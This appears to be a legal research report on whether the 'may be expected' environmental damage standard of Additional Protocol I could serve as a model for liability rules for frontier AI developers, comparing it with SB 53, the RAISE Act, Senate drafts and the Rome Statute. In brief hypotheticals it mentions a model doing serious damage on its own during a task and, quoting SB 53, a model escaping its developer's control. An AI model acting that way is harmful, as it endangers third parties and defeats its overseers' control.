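# "May be expected to cause": the wartime environmental damage standard of Additional Protocol I as a model for AI developer liability

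## The treaty rule and the question it raises for AI developers

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and protects the victims of international armed conflicts, meaning wars between states. Its Articles 35(3) and 55 extend that protection to the natural environment. They forbid ways of fighting that are intended to cause very great environmental damage or that "may be expected" to cause it. The words "may be expected" make the rule an expectation standard, meaning that it forbids conduct because serious harm could be expected from it, whether or not anyone intended the harm.

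Lawmakers face a related problem in deciding how much an AI company must have intended, known or foreseen before it is liable for harm from its systems. The company almost never wants the harm, and often nobody can say beforehand how likely it is, yet it could be very large. The wartime rule is one answer that states have already written down for a different kind of actor.

### The wording

The official text of Additional Protocol I appears in *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Article 35 contains the basic rules on how states may fight. Its first paragraph says that their right to choose methods or means of warfare "is not unlimited", and its second bans weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. The third bans methods or means that are "intended, or may be expected,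 to cause widespread ...".

Article 55(1) begins instead with a duty that "care shall be taken in warfare" to protect the environment against widespread, long-term and severe damage. Its second sentence repeats the ban from Article 35(3) but adds the condition that the damage must also be intended or expected "to prejudice the health or survival of the population".

The combined test has two parts, which *Protocol I Additional to the Geneva Convention of 12 August 1949* (Sands and Galizzi, 2012) also distinguishes. The first is expectation, which requires that someone meant to cause the damage or chose a method that could be expected to cause it. The second is the damage threshold, the size of harm at which the rule applies. Because the treaty joins its three adjectives with "and", damage must meet all of them. A method that is certain to ruin one field for one season satisfies the expectation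 part but falls below the threshold. A method with a remote chance of poisoning a whole region could meet the threshold but does not satisfy the expectation part.

Both articles prohibit the use of methods or means that are intended or may be expected to cause the damage, rather than the damage itself. In *The International Law of Armed Conflict and the Natural Environment*, Wiheba (2025) bases this distinction on the articles' wording and takes "expected" to cover incidental damage that is likely or reasonably foreseeable. An army can therefore break the rule even if no damage results, while an army that causes a disaster nobody could have foreseen has not broken it. Liability for accidents usually requires an injury, so anyone who borrows the wording for a compensation law has to add a requirement of actual harm or explain why the law should do without one.

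The ban in Articles 35(3) and 55 also applies whatever the military advantage. Article 51(5)(b) uses the same phrase for attacks that "may be expected" to kill civilians or damage their property, but prohibits them only where the loss would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. *Guidelines on the Protection of the Natural Environment in Armed Conflict* (Murphy, Obregón Gieseken and Gisel, 2020), by three legal advisers at the ICRC, describes the environmental ban as an absolute prohibition, which military necessity cannot override, and gives this as the reason the threshold is so high.

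Murphy and colleagues suggest a second reason by comparing the Protocol with ENMOD, the 1976 convention against hostile use of environmental modification techniques. ENMOD covers only deliberate manipulation of natural processes, but it joins its similar adjectives with "or", so meeting any one of them is enough. The Protocol also covers unintentional damage, but requires that the damage meet all three of its adjectives. The drafters may have accepted a narrow rule on the size of the damage in exchange for a wide rule on fault. Murphy and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, and the negotiating record contains no statement of the exchange in those terms, but it fits the two texts well.

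### Why there are two articles

Article 55 closely resembles Article 35(3). The negotiators debated whether to keep both and, on Wiheba's account of the records, concluded that the two had different aims. Article 35(3) is one of the treaty's fundamental limits on weapons and tactics, and it protects the environment as such. Hulme (2010), in *Taking care to protect the environment against damage*, notes that this part of the treaty is not restricted to warfare that affects land, so the article appears to cover the oceans and areas beyond any state's jurisdiction. Koppe (2013), in *The Principle of Ambituity and the Prohibition against Excessive Collateral Damage*, argues that none of the four traditional principles of the law of war (military necessity, distinction, proportionality and humanity) can explain a rule that protects nature regardless of its use to people, and proposes a fifth.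 A reader can agree that the article protects nature in this way without accepting the fifth principle.

Article 55, by contrast, belongs to the chapter on civilian objects. Its version of the ban requires a threat to the population, though its opening duty of care does not. Hulme classes that duty as one of conduct, not result, meaning that a state must take reasonable steps to avoid the damage but does not have to guarantee success. Those steps might include properly assessing the likely environmental effects, changing the weapon, target or timing, or calling off the attack. The defender also has duties, such as moving military objectives away from national parks.

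Opinions differ on the value of the care clause. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary, it seems to weaken the provision by leaving some latitude of judgment. Hulme considers it the "real gem" of the environmental articles. For the comparison with AI, this disagreement matters less than the fact that Article 55(1) combines a duty to take reasonable care, close to what national courts call negligence, with a flat ban on choices from which grave damage could be expected. A proposal to copy "the Protocol's standard" is incomplete until it specifies which of these rules to adopt.

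Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The state must therefore consider at the design stage what the weapon may be expected to cause. An AI developer is in roughly the same position before releasing a model, although Article 36 places the duty on the state, not the manufacturer.

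### Why states wrote the rule

The immediate cause of the treaty rule was the American use of herbicides in Vietnam. Biggerstaff and Schmitt (2023), in *Protecting the environment in armed conflict*, recount that President Kennedy authorised preparations in November 1961, and that in the following decade the US Air Force sprayed about 20 million gallons of the defoliant Agent Orange over Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos. By their figures, the spraying killed over five million acres of forest and some 500,000 acres of crops. Delegates at the Geneva conference of 1974–1977, which drafted the Protocol, had such figures before them. Murphy and colleagues cite a reference in the conference records to 90,000 tons of defoliants and plant-killers used over some 2.5 million hectares of South Vietnam.

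The words "may be expected" also remove the need to prove that anyone intended the lasting damage. In this case, the air force certainly meant to strip the trees to deny the enemy cover, but it is much harder to prove that anyone meant the land to suffer for decades.

### Whom the rule binds, and how firmly

As a treaty, the Protocol binds the states that have joined it, which numbered 169 by April 2010. It applies to their conduct in international armed conflicts. The United States has not ratified it. Customary international law can still bind a state outside the treaty. It consists of unwritten rules that arise when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it.

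The ICRC holds that the ban has become customary law. Murphy and colleagues repeat that view and add that the rule arguably applies in civil wars too. They also report that the United States appears to be a "persistent objector" to the rule in general, meaning a state that has openly opposed a customary rule since it began to form and is therefore exempt from it. France, the United Kingdom and the United States have objected in the same way to the rule's application to nuclear weapons.

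The disagreement is somewhat wider than this. Wiheba cites statements by Canada and France denying that the articles are customary law, whether or not nuclear weapons are involved. Wiheba also suggests that the American statements are better understood as denying that such a customary rule exists than as seeking an exemption from one. Biggerstaff and Schmitt find the American position reasonable. They argue that customary law requires states to hold back deliberately and from a sense of legal duty, and that there is little evidence of any state abandoning an operation because it risked environmental damage on this scale. One of them is a US Army lawyer and both know the American military from the inside, which may colour their judgment, just as the ICRC's mission to strengthen humanitarian law may colour its own. The Canadian and French statements are difficult to reconcile with the ICRC's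 view because both governments are parties to the Protocol. It is safe to conclude that the rule firmly binds the parties to the Protocol and that its force beyond them is in dispute.

The American objections broadened over time. In 1977, according to Biggerstaff and Schmitt, the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected the environmental articles to have no significant military impact. By 1985 they were less sure and worried, for example, about attacks on oil tankers and on ships with chemical cargoes. In their review, they recommended a reservation (a statement by which a state excludes part of a treaty when joining it) against four words, "or may be expected". They reasoned that without those words the problem of collateral ecological damage would disappear and the remaining obligations would be essentially those of ENMOD. Two years later the government decided against ratification, and a State Department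 lawyer called the articles "too broad and ambiguous". The 1985 advice shows that officers who would have had to follow the rule attributed most of its additional burden to the expectation standard and were ready to accept a ban on intended damage.

### Grades of fault and kinds of liability

Legal systems use different terms, but most responsibility for harm, from wanting it to merely causing it, falls into five grades. A garden bonfire illustrates all five.

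| Grade | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Acting in order to cause the harm | A gardener lights a fire to burn down the neighbour's shed. |
| Knowledge | Acting while practically certain that the harm will follow, without aiming at it | The gardener only wants to burn off a hedge, but knows that the shed behind it will go up too. |
| Recklessness | Consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk of harm | The gardener sees sparks blowing towards the shed, realises that it may catch fire, and carries on. |
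| Negligence | Failing to take the care a reasonable person would take against foreseeable harm | The gardener goes indoors and leaves the fire burning, without a thought for the shed. |
| Strict liability | A duty to pay for harm caused, even by someone who took all reasonable care | The gardener takes every sensible precaution, a freak gust carries a spark to the shed, and the gardener must pay. |

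The phrase "may be expected" is not on this list. It requires less than intent, since the treaty presents it as an alternative to intent, and more than strict liability, since the ban doesn't cover damage that nobody could have expected. Where it falls between the two depends on whose expectation counts and how probable the harm must be.

The grade a law requires tends to vary with the consequence it attaches, and three kinds of liability matter here. State responsibility is what one state owes to others for breaking international law. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a state that violates the treaty liable to pay compensation "if the case demands", and responsible for everything members of its armed forces do. Criminal liability falls on individuals and leads to punishment. Civil liability is the duty of a person or company to compensate those they have injured, normally after a lawsuit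 under national law.

The Protocol sets different standards for states and individuals. States must answer for breaches of its environmental ban, which requires only an expectation of damage. The grave breaches listed in Article 85, which count as war crimes, must be committed "wilfully", and certain attacks also require knowledge that excessive civilian loss will follow. Damage to the natural environment as such is not on that list. Article 86(2) sets a lower standard for commanders who fail to stop their subordinates, requiring only that they had information which "should have enabled them to conclude" that a breach was under way or about to happen. The Protocol does not cover civil claims against private companies. This is a real gap in the analogy, because civil liability is the kind most directly at issue when people ask who should pay for harm from AI.

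### The question for AI

Suppose a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, releases a model. A stranger later uses it to disable a hospital network, or the model itself does serious damage during a task nobody thought dangerous. The company did not want this, though its tests may have suggested that it could happen without showing how likely it was. If the law requires intent, the company will almost never pay, but under strict liability it pays whenever the model caused the harm, however careful the company was. The choice of liability standard therefore decides most such cases before a court hears any evidence.

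The law could adopt an expectation standard modelled on the Protocol's, require a guilty state of mind (intent, knowledge or at least recklessness), rely on ordinary negligence, or impose strict liability. Supporters of these four positions disagree about how probable and how large the harm must have been, who must have been able to foresee it, and who owes the duty.

The Protocol can serve as a model for drafting AI liability law. Most of the world's states have accepted its wording, and there is a record of nearly fifty years of argument over what it means and of which governments refuse to be bound by it. It is not a precedent in the usual legal sense of an earlier decision that later courts must follow or at least take seriously, because it addresses states at war and no court has to apply it to a software company. No published work appears to make the comparison directly. This report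 draws it from separate literatures on the law of armed conflict and on AI liability, whose writers should not be taken to endorse it. A legislature could adopt only part of the model. It could combine the expectation standard with a lower damage threshold, or keep the high threshold and require recklessness, so each part needs its own justification.

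## The case for an expectation standard

Under an expectation standard, a frontier developer would be liable if a reasonably informed developer in its position could have expected catastrophic harm from releasing a model, even if the company itself had never thought about the harm. The phrase "may be expected" is only part of the Protocol's standard. The surrounding rules, and how lawyers read them, determine who has to look for the danger, when they have to look, and whether a good enough reason excuses going ahead.

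### An objective test

Articles 35(3) and 55 leave open whose expectation counts. If it is the commander's, a commander who never considered the environmental damage cannot break the rule, but if it is that of a reasonably informed person in the commander's place, failing to consider the damage is no defence. The first reading is awkward because it binds an officer who commissions a study of the likely damage to its findings, while leaving an officer who commissions no study free to attack.

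The closest judicial authority supports the second reading. In December 2003, the United Nations tribunal for crimes committed in the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. Article 51(5)(b) bans attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive civilian loss. Under paragraph 58 of the judgment, the test is whether "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", using the available information sensibly, could have expected the excessive casualties.

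Under this test, judges consider what a reasonable person in the attacker's actual situation would have expected. An attacker's honest failure to foresee the deaths therefore does not make the attack lawful. But the judges may not assume the attacker knew facts that came out later or that nobody in that position could have obtained.

Galić concerns civilian casualties. Applying its test to environmental damage is an inference, but a fair one, since both rules use the same phrase in the same treaty. The objective test determines whether an attack was unlawful. To convict someone of launching a disproportionate attack, the judges also required proof that the attacker acted wilfully and knew the circumstances that made the casualties expectable. A claim for compensation against an AI company looks more like the inquiry into unlawfulness, so supporters of an expectation standard can rely on paragraph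 58 without arguing that executives should be criminally liable.

The ICRC's *Guidelines on the Protection of the Natural Environment in Armed Conflict* apply the objective reading to the environmental ban and cite Galić in support. On this reading, the relevant damage is everything that is reasonably foreseeable, based on information from all sources, when the army uses the weapon or tactic. Twelve states, including Australia, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, made similar declarations when they ratified the Protocol. Australia's declaration covers Articles 51 to 58, which include Article 55 but not Article 35(3). In it, Australia says that commanders have to act on "their assessment of the information from all sources" available at the time.

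The declaration is probably meant to keep commanders from being judged in hindsight, although a government lawyer could cite the word "their" to argue that the commander's own judgment is decisive. The word "available" is also ambiguous. It could cover only the reports already on the commander's desk, or also those the commander could have obtained with a telephone call.

Foreseeable damage includes indirect damage. Murphy and colleagues give the example of a weapon that contaminates groundwater, which then carries the poison to springs in several other places. They also cite the Gulf War of 1990–1991, when burning oil wells deposited soot on more than half of Kuwait, roughly 8,000 square kilometres, far more than the fires themselves covered. The whole affected area counts if someone intended or could have expected the spread.

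A language model damages a hospital indirectly, through a user who asks for help with an attack or through software that the model operates, and the harm then spreads to every hospital that depends on the same network. A liability rule that counted only direct effects would cover almost none of the catastrophes that people worry about. The Protocol's approach covers indirect effects, but only those that a reasonably informed person could have foreseen.

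### The duty to find out

An objective test must still specify how much a reasonable person would know. Murphy and colleagues reason that nobody can break the environmental ban unless it is possible to know or infer that a given method will, or probably will, cause damage on the prohibited scale. They therefore hold that those who use a method must learn about its potential effects as far as possible, and refrain from using it if the expected damage reaches the threshold. Those effects include harm that takes a long time to appear, such as the cancers and birth defects associated with the defoliants used in Vietnam, and harm that unexploded weapons may cause after the fighting ends.

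The ICRC infers this duty from the ban itself and from related duties of precaution, but the treaty does not state it explicitly. A state that disputes the ban's customary status is unlikely to accept the ICRC's interpretation. Still, it is hard to see how an objective test could work without a similar duty. If commanders could satisfy the test using only the information they already had, the well-informed person in the test would know only what they had chosen to find out.

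Suppose two companies train similar models. One tests whether its model can help an amateur shut down a hospital network, finds that it can, and releases it anyway. The other runs no such test, although researchers elsewhere have published results showing that models of this kind can do it. A rule that requires actual knowledge reaches the first company and may well miss the second. An objective test with a duty to find out reaches both, because a reasonably informed developer would have read the published work and checked. This is probably the best single argument for the expectation standard as applied to AI, where most of the evidence about a new model is in the hands of the company that built it, and where the company decides how much of that evidence to create. (Whether the duty might instead lead companies to test less is a question about whose knowledge should count.)

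What a reasonable person would expect also changes over time. When states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, they had few well-studied examples of environmental ruin in war apart from Vietnam. Murphy and colleagues hold that an assessment made today must use current knowledge, including what scientists have since learned about how damage accumulates and spreads through an ecosystem. A method whose consequences were once unforeseen could therefore be unlawful if an army used it again now.

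The timing of a decision would matter more for AI developers than it does for armies. A company that runs a model on its own servers decides every day to keep offering it. If research in March shows that the model can do something dangerous, the company may be blameless for offering it in January but not for keeping it running in April. A company that has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot take them back, so its liability would depend almost entirely on what it could have expected on the day of release.

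### A ceiling that advantage cannot lift

The environmental ban, unlike the rule on civilian losses, does not weigh the damage against military advantage. If burning an oil depot may be expected to poison a whole region for decades, the commander may not burn it, even if the depot is a lawful target and burning it would shorten the war. Murphy and colleagues call the ban an "absolute ceiling of permissible destruction". They took the phrase from a US Army handbook, even though the United States has never joined the Protocol. The handbook does not state official policy.

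Under a ceiling for AI, a company could not cite a model's medical or economic value to defend a release that could be expected to cause a catastrophe. One reason to want such a rule is that whoever weighs the benefits against the harm has a stake in the result. A commander tends to rate the coming victory highly, and a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model will tend to rate its benefits highly too. Another reason is that the people who would suffer are usually not the people who gain, so a balancing test allows a company to weigh its customers' convenience against the lives of strangers who never agreed to the tradeoff.

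The ceiling also changes the role of safety measures. In an ordinary negligence case, a defendant who took every reasonable precaution wins, even if some danger remained. Under a ceiling, precautions help only if they reduce the harm that may be expected. A developer can release a model if filtering dangerous requests, limiting access and monitoring use bring the expected harm below the threshold. If it could still expect a catastrophe after taking every precaution it can afford, it must withhold the model.

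### Liability before the harm

An army can break the environmental ban without causing any damage. An AI law modeled on the ban could let a regulator or a court stop a release, or fine the company for it, before anyone was hurt. Alternatively, the law could allow compensation only after an injury, with liability based on what harm could be expected on the day the company released the model.

An expectation standard that doesn't require injury is more useful against very large harms. Compensation does little for people who have died, and the amount owed could exceed the company's assets. The standard also makes liability depend less on luck. If two companies take the same indefensible risk and only one causes injury, a rule that requires injury leaves the other free to take the risk again.

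An expectation standard creates problems of proof. If a court acts before any harm occurs, it has no accident to examine and must rely on test results, expert testimony and experience with earlier models, all of which the parties will dispute. After a disaster, the harm nearly always seems more foreseeable than it did beforehand. Judges would have to assess what could be expected at the date of release, but that rule can't guarantee that they will set hindsight aside.

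Article 36 moves the inquiry earlier still by requiring states to review new weapons from the design stage. This is practical because a design is cheaper to change than an arsenal, and because an army that has already paid for a weapon has reasons to find it lawful. A developer comes under the same pressure as its launch date approaches. A comparable AI rule would require assessments during training and again before the company uses the model in its own research, which may happen long before any public release.

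The committee that prepared the text of Article 36 reported that a state reviewing a weapon has to consider its normal or expected use but need not analyse every possible misuse, since people can misuse almost any weapon in a prohibited way. Misuse by strangers is one of the main dangers of AI. A legislature that copied Article 36 word for word might leave that danger out, unless it specified that misuse a developer can predict counts as an expected use.

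### Hulme's argument for the duty of care

Hulme thinks the duty to take care in Article 55(1) is more valuable than the article's flat ban, which attracts most of the attention. National military manuals give some idea of what the duty requires. The Dutch manual of 1993 requires attention to environmental protection, and the Swedish manual of 1991 requires caution. Hulme compares the duty to taking care when crossing a road, and a good-faith effort has to be more than a formality.

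The army's assessment of an attack has to cover how different environmental effects might combine, and if it reveals a danger on the prohibited scale, the army has to act on that finding. The army also has to be more cautious where the surroundings are more fragile or more valuable. Hulme contrasts this with the "due regard" for the environment that the ICRC's study of customary law proposes. Due regard involves balancing interests, and the regard due could be very small.

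The duty of care covers cases that the ban may miss. If a company releases a model without any serious assessment, a disaster follows, and experts disagree about whether anyone could have expected it, a claim based on expectation may fail for lack of proof. A claim based on care can start from the missing assessment, which is much easier to prove, although the injured parties would still have to show that a proper assessment would have made a difference.

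Hulme defends the duty but acknowledges that it is weak as it stands. It applies only to damage that might be widespread, long-term and severe, so an assessment that predicts anything less will probably satisfy it. Hulme also concedes that much of the duty's influence remains an aspiration. Even so, Hulme argues that removing the threshold could ask too much of states, and that a very low one could encourage the box-ticking that the duty should prevent. Replacing it with a threshold of "significant" harm would be less objectionable, but is unlikely.

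That argument applies well to AI developers. A developer that must document every conceivable harm from a chatbot, including bad recipes, will have its compliance department fill in a template. It is more likely to think seriously if it has to consider only a few extreme outcomes.

### The nearest AI rules

American legislators have enacted or proposed several rules that resemble parts of this scheme, but none combines an objective expectation of harm with a ceiling.

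| Rule | Trigger | Consequence | Can benefits justify the risk? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol, Article 35(3) | Methods that are intended, or may be expected, to cause the damage | A ban on using them | No | Binds the parties to the treaty |
| California's SB 53 | "Foreseeable and material risk" of catastrophe | Duties to plan, publish and report | Largely left to the company | In force |
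| New York's RAISE Act, first text | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | A ban on deploying the model | Probably, through the word "unreasonable" | Ban apparently removed before the law took its final form |
| Senate draft of September 2026 | Catastrophic risk, exact wording unpublished | A duty of care and a government power to block release | Unknown | Talks stalled |

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, comes closest to the wording of an expectation standard. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the listed dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control.

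"Foreseeable" sets an objective test, as "may be expected" does in the Protocol. But SB 53 applies its test to a risk, while the Protocol applies its test to the damage itself. An engineer can foresee a risk of fire in a building without expecting the building to burn. The Californian wording therefore seems to cover less likely harms, though this depends on how probable damage has to be before it "may be expected".

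The larger difference is in the legal consequences of expecting harm. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A company that accurately describes a catastrophic risk and follows its published framework does not violate the statute by releasing the model, however high the risk. The statute also gives injured people no new claim for compensation if the risk comes true. It may help them indirectly, since a company's published assessment is good evidence of what the company could have expected.

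SB 53 also differs from the Protocol in its use of the words "in a single incident". Murphy and colleagues count cumulative damage, so many small contaminated areas can together qualify as widespread. A model that assisted hundreds of separate frauds or break-ins, each of moderate size, could do enormous damage without meeting the Californian definition. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that both state laws contain the single-incident requirement but a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, does not. The draft also defines a critical safety incident without requiring that anyone has been hurt, which brings it closer to the Protocol's approach of judging conduct before the damage occurs.

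New York went further at first. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". This ban on conduct applied before any injury and regardless of the developer's intent. The bill also dealt fairly carefully with misuse, a question that Article 36 leaves open. Harm done by another person counted against the developer only if that person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable result of the developer's activities, the developer's part in it was substantial, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it.

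This ban is still not an absolute limit, because it covers only "unreasonable" risk. People usually decide whether a risk is reasonable by considering what they stand to gain from it, so the New York test is closer to the Protocol's rule on civilian casualties, which forbids excessive loss, than to its rule on the environment.

The ban does not seem to have survived. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the statutes now enacted in California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, a description that does not include a ban on deployment. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic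 harm, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. So far, state politicians have been more willing to make companies describe foreseeable catastrophes than to forbid them from taking the risk.

The Senate draft of September 2026 looks most like Article 55(1), because it joined a duty of care to a power of prohibition. Under the terms reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators also discussed requiring developers to demonstrate that they were taking reasonable precautions (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*).

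The draft's block would operate only when officials decided to use it, whereas the Protocol's ban binds an army without any prior ruling. The draft's standard of fault is also in doubt, because the headline of the first report on the talks, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), includes the word "known". If the bill covered only known risks, a company that had avoided finding out about a risk would have a defence, and the duty would be weaker than the Protocol's. However, the senators had published no text, so the word may only be the journalist's choice.

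Everett and Gold (2026) reported on 29 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the talks were at a standstill. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said there was still no agreement with the Democrats and that any committee vote would have to wait for the session between the November election and the new Congress.

By 4 December, attention had moved to other bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious federal bills on frontier AI, not including the Cruz draft. All three would let the government block dangerous models, so that part of the idea has continued after the talks. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. As described, this goes beyond an expectation standard, because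 liability does not seem to depend on whether anyone could have foreseen the action.

### Whether a ceiling would forbid too much

The ceiling is the Protocol's most distinctive feature and the easiest to attack. A powerful model might speed up the search for new medicines, make electricity cheaper and save many lives. If the law forbids its release because of the harm that could be expected, without weighing the benefits, people will die who would otherwise have lived. An army that gives up one weapon can normally use another, but a powerful model may have no substitute.

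Supporters of the ceiling reply that only extreme harm triggers it, and the record of the environmental ban supports them. Murphy and colleagues report that a committee reviewing NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which seriously polluted a number of sites, did not find that the damage reached the threshold. A claims commission reached the same view of environmental losses in the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea. Below the threshold, the ordinary weighing of harms and benefits continues. A developer above it does not have to give up on release. Just as a commander can change the weapon or the timing of an attack, the developer can release the model to fewer people or without its most dangerous abilities.

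The reply works when considering the benefits would not change the decision. Suppose a model will save 10,000 lives through better medicine, but there is a 60% chance that it will lead to a catastrophe killing a million people. The expected loss is 600,000 lives, so a ceiling, which ignores the benefits, and a balancing test both forbid the release. The two rules can disagree only if the benefits are also enormous.

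If the chance of the same catastrophe were one in a thousand, the expected loss would fall to 1,000 lives, and a simple balancing test would allow the release. A ceiling would still forbid it if a one-in-a-thousand chance were enough for harm to be "expected", but not if the harm had to be probable. The reply therefore depends on how courts read "expected".

It depends just as much on the size of the harm. If the chance is again 60% but the feared event would kill 51 people, just enough to satisfy SB 53, the expected loss is about 31 lives against 10,000 saved, and a ceiling would forbid a model that almost anyone would want. The drafters of the Protocol could leave out balancing because they set the damage threshold so high. If a legislature combined the ceiling with the thresholds now in American AI laws, it would lose that protection, and the objection would be right.

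## The case for requiring knowledge, recklessness or intent

When states made the Protocol's environmental ban a crime, they left out its expectation standard. Under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), commanders can be convicted if they knew an attack would cause grave environmental damage, but not if they merely should have expected it. Many of the governments that negotiated the Statute had already accepted "may be expected" as a rule between states. They chose a stricter standard when a conviction could send a person to prison, and that choice is the best evidence for the view that grave liability should require a guilty mind.

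### From a ban to a war crime

Article 8(2)(b)(iv) of the Statute makes it a war crime to launch an attack intentionally "in the knowledge that such attack will cause" certain kinds of harm, including widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. The damage must also be "clearly excessive" in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The Statute copies the Protocol's damage threshold word for word, but the rest of the offence is narrower than the Protocol's rule.

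Requiring an intentional attack excludes some conduct that the Protocol's ban covers. The ban applies to any method or means of warfare, while Article 49 of the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. An army that bulldozes a forest to deny the enemy cover has used a method of warfare but arguably has not attacked anyone. The word "intentionally" excludes less, because it applies to launching the attack and not to the damage, and few commanders launch attacks by accident.

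Knowledge is the larger hurdle. Article 30 of the Statute defines knowledge of a consequence as awareness that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2014 the court's appeals judges equated this with virtual certainty when they upheld the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga's conviction for using child soldiers. Judges must also decide what the accused commander knew, rather than what the reasonably well-informed person of the Galić judgment would have known, so an officer who never looked into the likely damage has a defence.

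The words "clearly excessive" allow environmental damage to be weighed against military advantage, which the Protocol's environmental ban does not. They are also more lenient to the attacker than the Protocol's rule on civilian losses, which forbids losses that are merely "excessive". To be convicted, the commander must have known that the damage would be out of proportion. A footnote in the Elements of Crimes, where the member states set out what prosecutors must prove, requires the accused to have made that value judgment personally. It is unclear how far a sincere but absurd judgment would excuse the accused.

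Suppose a commander burns an oil depot, believing there is a 70% chance that this will poison the region for decades. The attack is probably unlawful under the Protocol, because damage that likely can be expected. Under the Rome Statute, the commander lacks the required knowledge, because 70% is well short of virtual certainty. Even if the commander had been 99% sure, the prosecution would still have to prove that the damage was clearly excessive compared with the value of destroying the depot, and that the commander knew this.

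As under the Protocol, the damage need not occur. The crime is complete when the commander launches an attack that would cause it.

### Why punishment needs a guilty mind

The ICC can imprison people for up to 30 years, or for life in the most serious cases. Such a sentence expresses blame as well as deterring others, and people generally blame someone who knowingly ruined a region far more than someone who caused the same damage by misjudging the wind. If the law punished both alike, the public could no longer tell from a conviction whether the defendant had caused the damage knowingly or by misjudgment.

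Fair notice is a separate reason to require knowledge, recklessness or intent. People should be able to tell in advance which conduct is criminal, both so that they can avoid it and so that prosecutors cannot decide afterwards whom to pursue. Article 22 of the Rome Statute therefore requires judges to interpret the definitions of crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. A test based on what a reasonable person would have expected gives a commander less warning than one based on the commander's own knowledge, because the commander has to predict what judges will later consider reasonable.

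Both reasons also apply to an AI executive facing prison. Specialists disagree about what new models can do, and requiring proof of what the executive knew on the day of release partly protects the executive from a jury's hindsight.

Requiring a culpable state of mind protects defendants, but it also makes convictions harder to obtain, as the environmental clause shows. The ICC has never convicted anyone under that clause. In 2024 the court issued warrants under Article 8(2)(b)(iv) against senior Russian officers for strikes on Ukraine's power grid, but for excessive harm to civilians and civilian objects, not for damage to the environment.

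In December 2025 the ICC prosecutor's office published its *Policy on Addressing Environmental Damage Through the Rome Statute*. A policy cannot amend the treaty, so Article 30 still sets the mental element unless a crime has its own requirement, and a charge under the environmental clause still requires actual knowledge. Prosecutors can avoid that requirement by charging some other crimes. To convict someone who poisoned farmland to starve civilians, for example, they must prove the intent to use starvation as a weapon, but not that the accused knew the land would suffer damage on the Protocol's scale.

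### The ecocide definition

In June 2021 a panel of twelve lawyers, convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation and chaired by Philippe Sands and Dior Fall Sow, tried to find a position between the two treaties. It proposed adding a crime of ecocide to the Rome Statute, covering "unlawful or wanton acts committed with knowledge that there is a substantial likelihood" of severe environmental damage that is also widespread or long-term. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed an ecocide amendment to the ICC's member states in September 2024.

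The panel considered Article 30's requirement of virtual certainty too narrow because it would miss people who go ahead despite a high risk. "Substantial likelihood" lowers the required probability and makes recklessness sufficient. The accused must still have been aware of the likelihood, so the definition keeps the Rome Statute's focus on the individual's state of mind. A mining executive who never asked what the waste would do to the river would escape conviction unless the prosecution could prove that the executive suspected the harm.

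"Wanton" adds a second mental element, which the panel defined as reckless disregard for damage that would be clearly excessive in relation to the social and economic benefits anticipated. If the act is already unlawful, the prosecution does not have to prove that it was wanton. A lawful project becomes criminal only if its expected damage clearly outweighs its expected benefits and those responsible recklessly disregarded that damage.

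| | Protocol (1977) | Rome Statute (1998) | Ecocide proposal (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Methods or means of warfare | Attacks in an international armed conflict | Unlawful or wanton acts, in peace or war |
| Foresight required | Damage "may be expected" | Knowledge that damage will follow | Knowledge of a substantial likelihood |
| Whose foresight | A reasonably informed person's | The accused's own | The accused's own |
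| Benefits weighed | No | Yes, against military advantage | Only if the act is otherwise lawful |
| Main consequence | Responsibility of the state | Prison | Prison |

Critics object that these terms are too vague for criminal law. Nobody can say exactly when a likelihood becomes substantial. A dam may flood a forest and bring electricity to millions of people, and there is no agreed unit for comparing the two. If the directors of the dam company cannot tell beforehand whether they would be committing a crime, the definition does not give fair notice.

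The panel answered in its commentary that it had built the definition largely from existing language. The Rome Statute punishes "wanton" destruction of property and uses the phrase "clearly excessive", and the terms describing the damage come from the treaties of the 1970s. Unlike the Protocol, the panel's text also defines each of its main terms.

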